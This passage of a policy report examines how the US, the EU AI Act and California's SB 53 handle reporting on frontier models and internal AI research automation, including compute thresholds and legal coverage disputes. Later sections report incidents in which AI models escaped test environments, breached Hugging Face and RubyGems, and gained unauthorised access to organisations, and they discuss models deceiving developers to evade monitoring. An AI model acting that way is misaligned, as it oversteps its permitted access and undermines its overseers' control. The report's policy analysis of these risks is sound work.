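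Officials also could not have worked out the speedup from a series of filings. They would have seen the size of training runs and some test results change from quarter to quarter, but not whether AI assistance had caused any improvement.

In August 2026 the Institute for Progress described the kinds of data that would help. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) suggest that companies publish, among other things:

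- how their numbers of human researchers and their use of AI for research change over time;
- how much computing goes to experiments that AI designed, compared with those that people designed;
- how often people review or correct the work they delegate to AI;
- how far internal models are ahead of public ones.

The cluster reports come closest to the second item, but they would have given only the total computing power at each site. A company could double the share of its chips that run AI-designed experiments without changing that total.

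### The rescission and the arguments about it

Trump revoked Biden's order on the first day of his second term through "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* identifies as Executive Order 14148. The comment period on the proposed rule had closed 101 days earlier. The revocation removed the instruction that the rule was meant to carry out. The government never finalised the rule, as Fist and colleagues confirm, so no company ever had to file a quarterly report under it.

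Opponents argued for ending the duty well before the election. The House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up* (2024) records the Republican majority's argument at a March 2024 hearing that parts of the order had no basis in statute, bypassed Congress and would hold back American innovation. The subcommittee's chair, Nancy Mace, said that developers would have to tell the government if they were even considering a new AI system, and that this would set a dangerous precedent. Her description overstated the duty, because the order required a company to have shown an intent to develop a model, and the thresholds excluded nearly every model then in use.

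The direct burden was also small. BIS estimated that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports, roughly the working time of two and a half full-time employees, or about 330 hours for each of 15 companies. The agency made this estimate before it had written the detailed questions, and companies might have spent much more on legal review. BIS also expected more companies to pass the thresholds over time, although it could have raised the thresholds in response. Even at ten times the estimate, the cost would have been minor for a company that can afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

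Developers did not need the government's permission to train or release a model, so the reports themselves would not have delayed anyone. The argument about innovation therefore depends mostly on indirect effects. A leak could have helped competitors or foreign spies, and a later administration could have used the reports as a basis for stricter rules. These were predictions at the time of the hearing, because BIS had issued its survey less than two months before.

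Gerry Connolly, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, rejected the charge of overreach, according to Akin Gump's *House Committees Hold Hearings on AI Implementation and IP Protections* (2024). Kolt and colleagues expect reports to lead to better-targeted rules. As an example of what regulators miss without them, they point out that early drafts of the European Union's AI Act did not address foundation models. They add that a duty to report test results could discourage developers from neglecting safety to move faster.

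The rescission ended a mandatory source of advance notice to the federal government about large training runs and clusters. The duty had never required companies to report figures on AI's share of research, and in 2026 Fist and colleagues found that companies still disclosed most information about research automation voluntarily or not at all. Reviving the old rule unchanged would give officials advance notice of large new models, but no information about how much those models were contributing to the development of their successors.

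Congress could have met the legal objection by writing the reporting duty into a statute, which would also have made it harder to undo. Biden created the duty by executive order and Trump ended it the same way, although the rescission did not repeal section 705. In June 2026 Trump signed a new order under which developers can volunteer to give the government early access to powerful models.

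## What a training-compute threshold leaves out

Biden's order used training compute to decide which models companies had to report, and laws in the European Union and California also use it. Such a threshold identifies the companies that train the largest models, but it does not measure what those companies do with a model after training, when the model can start to do research.

### Why lawmakers chose training compute

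Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the most detailed case for the measure. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts from the planned model size and amount of data. A company that rents out chips can check the figure without seeing the model's design. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold spares small companies and universities. Heim and Koessler put the cost of a 10²⁶ FLOP run at about $70 million, assuming a low rental price for chips, and a 10²⁵ FLOP run at a tenth of that. The European Commission gave a similar reason, that compute is "straightforward for providers to estimate", according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

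*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators could also roughly predict a model's capabilities from its training compute when developers improved models mainly through larger pre-training runs. But compute is only indirectly linked to risk. More compute reduces a model's prediction errors, fewer errors usually mean more capability, and more capability usually means more risk. None of these correlations is perfect, so Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

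### The same compute spent on training and on use

Two approximations apply to most language models. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and active parameters are the parameters it uses to process each token.

- Training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens
- Inference FLOP ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

When a model processes a token, it performs about one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, which gives the 2. Training does the same and then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change. This backward step takes about twice as much computation as the first, for a total of 6. The first formula matches an official example in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, where a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens uses 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

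Now take a model with 200 billion active parameters and about 83 trillion training tokens:

1. Training uses 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (8.3 × 10¹³), or about 10²⁶ FLOP.
2. Inference uses 2 × (2 × 10¹¹), or 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token.
3. Another 10²⁶ FLOP therefore pays for about 250 trillion tokens of inference.
4. At 50 tokens a second, one copy of the model would need some 158,000 years to produce them.

A company would run many copies at once. A cluster that trained this model in 116 days could then run about 500,000 copies continuously for the next 116 days.

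These rough figures probably overstate the output. The formulas leave out the extra computation needed to process long documents. They also count tokens the model reads as well as those it writes, and an AI agent may read far more than it writes. Chips tend to run less efficiently during inference than during training, so the second 10²⁶ FLOP could take longer than the first. Even if the true output were a tenth as large, the company would have 50,000 copies at work.

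Suppose the company reported the model when training passed 10²⁶ FLOP, then set all the copies to writing code and running experiments for its successor. Under a rule that counts only training compute, the company would have nothing new to report, because the model's training total has not changed. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the European, former US and emerging British thresholds and found that none creates a duty tied to inference. Europe is a partial exception, because compute used to generate training data counts towards the new model's total. That could at most make the company report the successor sooner, and officials still would not learn how much research the existing model was doing.

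### More inference per task

A model can use extra inference compute to reason for longer or to attempt a task several times. *More compute, more capability*, a 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute, measured how much this helps with cybersecurity tasks. The institute estimated the longest task, measured by how long it would take a human, that a model could complete 80 per cent of the time. For the best models, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Extra compute helped most where an agent could check its own work, for example by running code, as it can in much of AI research. On a health benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

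How far inference can replace training is disputed. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) suggests that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times more inference. This fits a rule of thumb from an earlier version of the paper, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), that ten times more inference is worth about five times more pre-training. By that rule, 10,000 times more inference would be worth about 600 times more pre-training.

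Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested this idea on public benchmark results in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. The paper concludes that a model with a tenth of the training compute needs about 25 times more inference to get the same score, almost exactly Ord's exchange rate. Its two token counts for a graduate-level science test, 111,300 and 1.6 million, imply a lower ratio of about 14 times. In these results, more inference could not make up for less training compute indefinitely, because scores levelled off as models used more tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher at every inference budget. Four steps in a row therefore look unlikely on this evidence. However, the useful inference budget has generally grown over time, and the analysis did not cover selecting the best answer from repeated attempts.

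Inference spending can also grow for an innocent reason. Greenblatt (2026) points out in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that models use more compute partly because they now take on larger tasks.

### Reinforcement learning and other later training

In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended not counting training done after pre-training, since fine-tuning usually added only about 1 per cent to a model's pre-training compute. That advice soon became outdated because of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Ord writes that the developer xAI reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training when it built Grok 4 in 2025.

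A small amount of compute at this stage can improve a model substantially. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, written by a research group with contributors from Google DeepMind, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o1. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, yet the score on a science test rose from 48 to 77 per cent. Part of that gain came from o1's longer reasoning when answering, and Epoch AI is not certain that o1 was built on GPT-4o. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a developer's technical report, gives a cleaner comparison. One model's coding score rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during reinforcement learning that cost $2.6 million. At Heim and Koessler's price for compute, $2.6 million would buy about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 4 per cent of 10²⁶.

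Ord estimates that Grok 4's later training took about 10²⁶ FLOP, but this training does not seem to have improved the model significantly. The same amount of compute can therefore improve a model much more or much less depending on the training method, and a threshold on total training compute does not account for this difference.

Lawmakers can at least include this compute in the total. *Thomson* (2026), another developer's report, follows the European guidelines and counts reinforcement learning compute, including 32 chips used only to score the model's answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan list harder cases. If a training run fails and restarts from a saved version, should the repeated work count twice? If a model keeps learning while people use it, does all of that use count as training? States could answer these questions differently, so the same model might be covered in one state and exempt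 in another.

### Distillation into smaller models

In distillation, a small student model learns to imitate a large teacher model. Training a student with 20 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a fortieth of a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, even if the teacher far exceeded that threshold. Epoch AI notes that Meta trained the smaller Llama 4 models by distillation, and that rules usually count only the student's own training.

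The student also uses a tenth as much compute per token as the 200-billion-parameter model above, so the same cluster could run ten times as many copies. If the student is good enough for routine coding, the company could greatly expand its automated research without training another model above the threshold.

Ord describes a more powerful version. A company gives a model extra inference to improve its answers, trains a new model to produce equally good answers without the extra inference, and repeats. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way and within 36 hours surpassed the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol. As of October 2025, Ord knew of no successful use of the method on language models and gave several reasons why it might fail. Cheap inference is one of the method's main inputs, and Ruiloba Portilla found that the cost of running a standard set of benchmarks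 at a given level of performance fell by a median factor of 73 a year, although estimates varied widely. Outsiders cannot tell from public data whether any company is running the loop.

### Software around a model and new uses for it

Developers can make a model more capable without further training by giving it tools, a memory, and access to files and other programs. Epoch AI's example is Claude Code, which makes Anthropic's Claude a much better coding assistant. Companies can also combine models. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large model just because each used less training compute. They also describe a capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge working with a weaker model that has it, and together the two could pose a risk that neither poses alone.

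A company can give a model a much larger role in building its successor without changing the model, its training compute or perhaps even its software. For example, the company might move the model from answering staff questions to running experiments, then let it start training runs without approval.

### More efficient algorithms

Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of two to six each year. If it fell by a factor of three each year, matching a model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP two years later.

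The rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives central estimates of fourfold to eightfold gains a year, but some of its ranges run from no gain to tenfold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gains depend on scale and come mostly from a few large changes. At 2023 compute levels, the switch to the transformer architecture, which most language models now use, accounted for 72 per cent of the measured gains on a logarithmic scale. If progress comes in jumps, a schedule that lowers the threshold by a fixed amount each year will be too strict in some years and too lenient in others.

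Automated research could make this problem much worse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that automation could quickly reduce the compute needed for a given capability, because finding better algorithms is mostly intellectual work. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company whose reported model discovers a more efficient architecture, which the company then uses to train a stronger model that stays below the threshold. As automation becomes more successful, the models it helps produce are more likely to fall below the threshold.

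### What a lower threshold would and would not fix

Lowering the threshold would make up for more efficient algorithms, at least until algorithms improve again. It would also cover larger distilled models, models that rely heavily on later training, and smaller models that become powerful with extra inference. Officials would know that these models exist, but not how much inference they use.

Lowering the threshold would not capture changes in software or new uses, because neither adds training compute. The leading developers already train models above 10²⁶ FLOP, so a lower threshold would mostly add other companies and smaller models to the register. It would provide no new information about what the leading developers' existing models do.

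A low threshold also covers many more developers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, proposes requiring official approval for training runs above 10²² FLOP and banning those above 10²⁴, according to Ruiloba Portilla. At Heim and Koessler's price, runs of those sizes would cost about $7,000 and $700,000. Such limits may suit a halt, but a reporting office that used them would receive filings from university laboratories and start-ups that have no large-scale automated research to report.

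### Other triggers

Lawmakers could instead tie the duty to a company's size, a model's measured abilities or the amount of AI work done inside the company.

| Trigger | Catches | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developers of the largest models, before training starts | Later improvements and all internal use | Low, since developers already plan their compute |
| Company spending or revenue | Large developers, whatever methods they use | Strong models from companies that spend little | Low, but the law must define AI spending and group related companies |
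| Measured capability | Strong models of any size | Abilities that nobody tests, or that need more inference than the test allows | High, with repeated expert testing and disputes over results |
| Amount of internal inference | Rapid growth in AI work inside a company | Small but important uses, and better work from the same compute | Moderate, with metering and rules to separate research from other work |

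Ball and Ramakrishnan illustrate a company-based trigger with a law that would cover anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. A company's spending changes more slowly than its training methods, and such a law could cover everything the company does, including internal AI use and security. In May 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) recommended lower thresholds to President Trump, of either $100 million a year spent on compute for frontier training or $500 million in AI revenue.

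By August the group had restored a compute threshold. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would cover a developer only if it has started training a model of at least 10²⁶ FLOP and has spent $100 million on training in the past year. This reopens a gap, since a developer could spend billions on many efficient models without any of them reaching 10²⁶ FLOP. ARI would have the regulator review the figure regularly and eventually adopt a definition based on capability.

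A trigger based on a model's capabilities is closest to what worries governments. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that a biology model trained with only 10²⁴ FLOP should be covered because of its capabilities. But a developer cannot test a model before it exists, and its abilities are hardest to judge during training. Test results also depend on how much inference compute the tester allows, so *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting scores across a range of compute budgets. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if finding a dangerous ability brought a company under the law, the company would have a reason not to look for it.

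A trigger based on inference compute would most directly address the 500,000 copies in the example. Ord objects that adding inference to a threshold makes it depend on how people use a model, when the aim was to regulate dangerous objects rather than dangerous uses. That dependence is an advantage for a duty to report internal use, however. The practical problems are more serious. A company that switched its research to a distilled model could do the same work with a tenth of the compute and drop below the trigger. Officials would also have to trust the company's own measurements of its inference compute. Ansari finds that 15 of 20 possible tools for monitoring, verifying or restricting inference already have a basis in commercial technology, but that they work only if the company running the model cooperates.

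### Compute as a first filter

Most defenders of compute thresholds accept these limits and propose a narrower use for them. Heim and Koessler would use a threshold only to find models that deserve a closer look, and would base decisions about safeguards on tests of what the models can do. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* also describes the threshold as a filter. A filter has to work early and cheaply, and the alternatives that track risk more closely are slower and more expensive to apply. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) concludes that compute, capability and risk thresholds serve different purposes and cannot replace one another.

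The evidence since then mostly supports this defence. Epoch AI expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing among the models with the most compute, and Ord points out that large models benefit from extra inference too. A small developer with an unusually efficient model might still stay below the threshold. But companies with enough chips to run hundreds of thousands of AI researchers are very likely to train large models as well, so a compute threshold should cover nearly all of them.

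A training-compute threshold cannot determine when developers should report again. A law needs a second rule for that, based on the calendar or on a change inside the company. ARI's proposal uses both. Once covered, a developer would report on its research automation every quarter, and within four business days of discovering a material change.

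## The European Union's duty to notify powerful models

The European Union's AI Act also uses a training-compute threshold. A company must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training starts. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. Lawyers disagree about whether the duty applies to a model that a company uses only internally.

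### From the threshold to the notice

The Act has rules for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and stricter rules for those with "systemic risk". This means, roughly, a risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model belongs to the stricter class in either of two cases:

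- It has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this once training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total.
- The Commission designates it because its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria include the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users.

Compute is only a rough guide to capability, so the Commission can use designation to include a small model that performs like the large model it was distilled from. The Commission can also change the 10²⁵ figure through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, without reopening the whole law.

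Article 52 requires a provider, the Act's term for the developer, to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the high-impact condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". Recital 112, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, explains that companies reserve computing power well in advance, so they know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission expects providers to estimate the total computing power before the main pre-training run begins.

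The notice must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. This is usually an estimate of training compute, which a provider can calculate from the running time of its chips or from the size of the model and its training data. The guidelines accept an error of up to 30 per cent.

Suppose a Californian developer plans to release a model in Europe with 150 billion active parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens.

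1. **1 March.** The developer calculates that pre-training will take 6 × (1.5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³), or 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It adds 0.3 × 10²⁵ for later training and now knows that the model will exceed the threshold.
2. **15 March.** This is the last day to notify the Commission.
3. **1 April.** Pre-training begins and runs for 90 days.
4. **4 May.** The running total passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer has already notified the Commission, so it owes no new notice.
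5. **1 August.** Staff start using the model to write code and run experiments for its successor. This does not require a notice either.
6. **15 September.** The developer releases the model.

The Commission would hear about this model four and a half months before internal use began. The EU deadline can be much earlier than the deadline in the US rule proposed in 2024. Under that rule, the company could have waited from 20 April until 15 July to report a new training run, but it would have to notify the Commission by 4 May. However, the notice would contain little more than the model's training compute. Article 52 does not require a second notice when staff start using the model or give it more of the research.

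A provider can contest the classification when it sends the notice. It must show that the model is an exception and presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. For example, the developer above might submit test results showing that its model performs far below the leading models. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the classification stands. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons.

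If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model, the Commission can still classify the model once it finds out. This is a useful backstop for models on sale, but a much weaker one for a model that nobody outside the company has seen.

### Whether the duty reaches internal use

The developer in the example always meant to sell its model in Europe, so it had to notify the Commission regardless of how its staff used the model. If it had instead decided to keep the model for its own research, whether it had to notify the Commission would depend on two legal terms and on the difference between a model and an AI system, which combines a model with other software such as an interface and tools.

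- A company **places a model or system on the market** when it first supplies it for distribution or use on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays.
- A company **puts a system into service** when it supplies the system for first use to someone else or "for own use in the Union".

Article 2 applies the Act to providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. For general-purpose models, it lists only placing on the market.

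The fullest case for covering internal use is *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from Apollo Research. Its most persuasive argument has four steps:

1. A model needs tools, data and permissions to do research, so the company has to build it into an AI system.
2. The company puts that system into service when its staff in the EU start to use it, because the definition includes a company's own use.
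3. Under recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market".
4. The rules for general-purpose models therefore apply, including the duty to notify.

Kwon and Casper also conclude that the Act would cover most models in operational use inside companies, but they rely on Pistillo's analysis, so their conclusion is not independent support. Another sentence in recital 97 supports this reading, since it provides that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations because of the harm they could do. Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would be strange because the Act would apply to a weak, specialised system that a company used internally but not to its most capable general-purpose model.

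Pistillo also considers a broader argument, that internal business use itself counts as placing a model on the market. One EU regulation defines commercial activity to include use in a trader's own business. But Pistillo accepts that the argument stretches the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market" and would remove most of the difference between the two legal terms. The Act also applies to people in the EU who use AI systems, and to foreign systems whose output is used in the EU. These provisions alone would not require a notice, because they cover systems and the duty to notify falls on the provider of a model.

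The first argument against coverage is that Article 2 mentions "putting into service" for systems but not for models, a difference that lawmakers presumably intended. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before their release. A company could argue that a model writing code for its successor fits this description. The preamble limits the exclusion to models used solely for such purposes, so the company would find it harder to claim for a model that also did security work or answered staff questions.

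Recital 97 also exempts companies from the obligations for models when they use their own models for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo cites the Commission's guidelines as support for covering internal use, because they include internal processes in their examples of placing a model on the market. But that example has the same two conditions as the recital, so it supports covering only some internal uses.

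The Act does not define "essential," so it is unclear whether AI research counts as essential for providing a product. If a model writes most of the code for a company's next product, the company arguably could not provide that product on time without it. The company could reply that its current products work without the internal model and that engineers could write the code more slowly. The sentence about systemic risk suggests that the exception should not apply to the most powerful models at all, but it appears only in the preamble.

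Pistillo's main argument has this weakness too. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles but do not allow a recital to override them. Pistillo uses this principle to reject a broad research exemption suggested by another recital, but an opponent could use it against the third step above. Pistillo could reply that recital 97 only clarifies what placing a model on the market means.

### The research exemptions

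Article 2 also has two exemptions for research. One of them, Article 2(8), exempts research, testing and development on a model before its provider releases it or puts it into service. Pistillo reads this as protecting the work of building a model but not the use of a finished model to build the next one. The provision does not specify which stages of development it covers, and a company may keep training a model while its staff use it.

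Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company builds and uses only for scientific research and development. A general-purpose model with several internal uses would not qualify. Whether a model used only for AI research qualifies depends on how "scientific" is interpreted, because the preamble separates scientific research from "product-oriented" research.

The Act doesn't define "scientific research" or "product-oriented research", so Pistillo borrows the distinction from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up or improving production. By analogy, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study how deception arises would be scientific. Using AI to make the company's chips run more efficiently would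 be product-oriented, as would most other work on a commercial successor.

Pistillo acknowledges several of the analogy's limits. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous but clearly scientific, so scale alone cannot determine whether a project counts as scientific research. Under EU data protection law, scientific research is a broader category that includes technological development and privately funded work. The purpose of research can also change. An AI system might discover a new learning method during basic research, and the company might then use it to train its next product.

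Where a company uses a model may matter more than either exemption. The definition of putting a system into service refers to a company's own use "in the Union", and Pistillo notes that it is unclear how courts will interpret this. Most leading developers are American, and one could give an internal model only to staff in San Francisco and argue that it never put the model into service in the EU.

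| Model | Must the company notify the Commission? |
|---|---|
| Planned for release in the EU | Yes, within two weeks of knowing that it will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Internal variant of a model already notified | Not separately, because the guidelines treat later versions from the same pre-training run as one model |
| Never released, but staff in the EU use it through internal tools | Disputed |
| Never released, and used only outside the EU | Probably not |

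Interpreting the Act to cover internal AI use fits its purpose better, but the argument against coverage follows the wording of Article 2 more closely. Pistillo calls the question open, and no EU court has decided it.

The Commission has stated that the Act's obligations apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). A company therefore cannot postpone its safety work on a covered model until release. But the Commission's statement does not settle whether the Act covers a model that the company will never release. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" and that there is no clear consensus on how the Commission's powers apply to models still in testing.

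### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to do this. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Meta declined to sign in 2025. Companies that do not sign must still comply with Article 55 and show by other means that they do.

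Signatories write a safety framework that explains how they will assess and manage risks. For a company's first model above the threshold, the framework is due within four weeks of the notice, or by 12 April in the example. The company must then assess risks throughout the model's life, including when it gives the model new tools or much more inference compute. It may continue to develop or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable under criteria it sets itself.

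The Code does address AI R&D automation. It lists the ability to automate AI research among the possible sources of systemic risk, so signatories have to consider it when they evaluate a model. They must also send the Commission a Model Report, which has to include:

- how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including in the "development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models";
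- which versions are on the market or in use, and how their safeguards differ;
- how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models.

These questions are much more relevant to this report than anything in the US rule proposed in 2024. The answer to the second would also reveal any internal version with weaker safeguards than the public one. But the Code does not require figures for AI's share of research or for research speedup. A company might answer the first question by saying that staff use the model to write training code and analyse experiments, which would be true whether the model did 5 per cent of the work or 80 per cent.

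The report also comes late, because companies must submit it when they place a model on the market. In the example, that is 15 September, more than six weeks after staff began using the model for research. Companies must update the report if the model changes enough to undermine their earlier argument that the risks are acceptable. The company decides when this has happened, and it could treat each change in a long series of small ones as unimportant. Kwon and Casper find that, for a model that stays internal, regulators would mainly see the company's general framework and any reports of serious incidents.

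Incident reports can concern a model at any stage of its life. The Code gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and up to 15 days for some other harms. These reports reveal accidents but not ordinary internal use, and they depend on companies filing them. In May 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public software repository. According to Soares, the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not submitted the report the Act required. The Commission evidently believes that the Act can cover incidents during testing.

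### Enforcement since August 2026

Until August 2026, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, could only ask for cooperation. The EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June, The Next Web reported. Since 2 August, the office has been able to demand documents, test models itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lawyer quoted by The Next Web pointed out that refusing to answer a request for information is itself punishable. Companies that released a model before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to make it comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

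Lawmakers have also amended the Act through a package called the AI Act Omnibus. According to Latham & Watkins' *Deciphering the EU AI Act*, the package's main effects are to delay the rules for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027 and to add rules on AI-generated intimate content. Neither change affects the duty to notify. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes a separate regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, that sets out how the Commission tests models and conducts cases that may end in a fine.

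The AI Office's power to demand information could fill much of the gap left by the notice and the Model Report. The office could ask a company what share of its research AI performs, if it needed the answer to judge whether the company had assessed its risks properly. One third of the members of a panel of 60 independent experts can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider, as the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains, though the AI Office may refuse. The panel discussed recursive self-improvement and incidents in which companies lost control of their models at a special meeting on 9 October 2026, according to the European Commission.

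So far the Commission has asked mainly about security. Its first formal requests went to more than 30 providers and asked about protection against security threats, independent testing and monitoring after release. It then turned to two incidents from the summer. OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had voluntarily provided documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

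The scientific panel contributed some of the questions. The companies had to describe every instance in which a model had escaped containment, say whether it had affected the EU, and explain what they had since changed in their risk assessments and safety practices, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Officials should learn a good deal from the answers about how the companies test unreleased models. The Commission has not described any questions about how much research those models do or how much faster research has become.

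On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) includes the Commission's response that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Any case would probably test how far the research exemptions extend. Some lawyers argue that the exemptions put testing outside the Act. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission might also point out that Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. The companies could answer that they had planned simulated tests and the models reached real systems by accident. A case about the OpenAI research prototype involved in the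 Hugging Face breach would force the Commission to say whether the Act covers models that stay inside a company.

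## State laws that require reports on internal use

Europe's AI Act leaves it unclear whether a developer must report a model that it never releases, but laws in three US states explicitly mention internal use. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect a year later. All three require the largest developers to send officials regular, confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, but none requires them to report how much research AI does.

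### What California requires

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing the stricter SB 1047, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). AGORA, a database of AI laws, has the full text under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliates.

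The revenue test leaves out a company that trains a huge model with investors' money and sells nothing. Such a company might use its models only internally, but it would not have to send the state any summaries. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to these definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the legislature could use those occasions to close this gap.

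A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and must then follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
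- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight; or
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The framework must cover ten topics. One is how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Others are how it protects the weights of unreleased models and how it reviews risks and safeguards before deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally". The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

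SB 53 also requires a public report on each new frontier model, but only when the developer makes the model available to others. For internal use, the law instead requires a large developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. The developer must send these summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets in writing.

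The office may show the summaries only to staff who need them, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public. Late amendments made them confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The legislature justified the secrecy by saying that publication could threaten public safety. Companies can still publish the information themselves, and Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies reuse these confidential reports for their public disclosures, leaving out the sensitive parts.

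Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's reporting form must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use. But the definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, as long as the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. If nobody was injured, a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would therefore probably count only if the model had also deceived its own developer.

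California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation, such as a missing summary or a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. That is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause does not apply to them.

### How New York and Illinois differ

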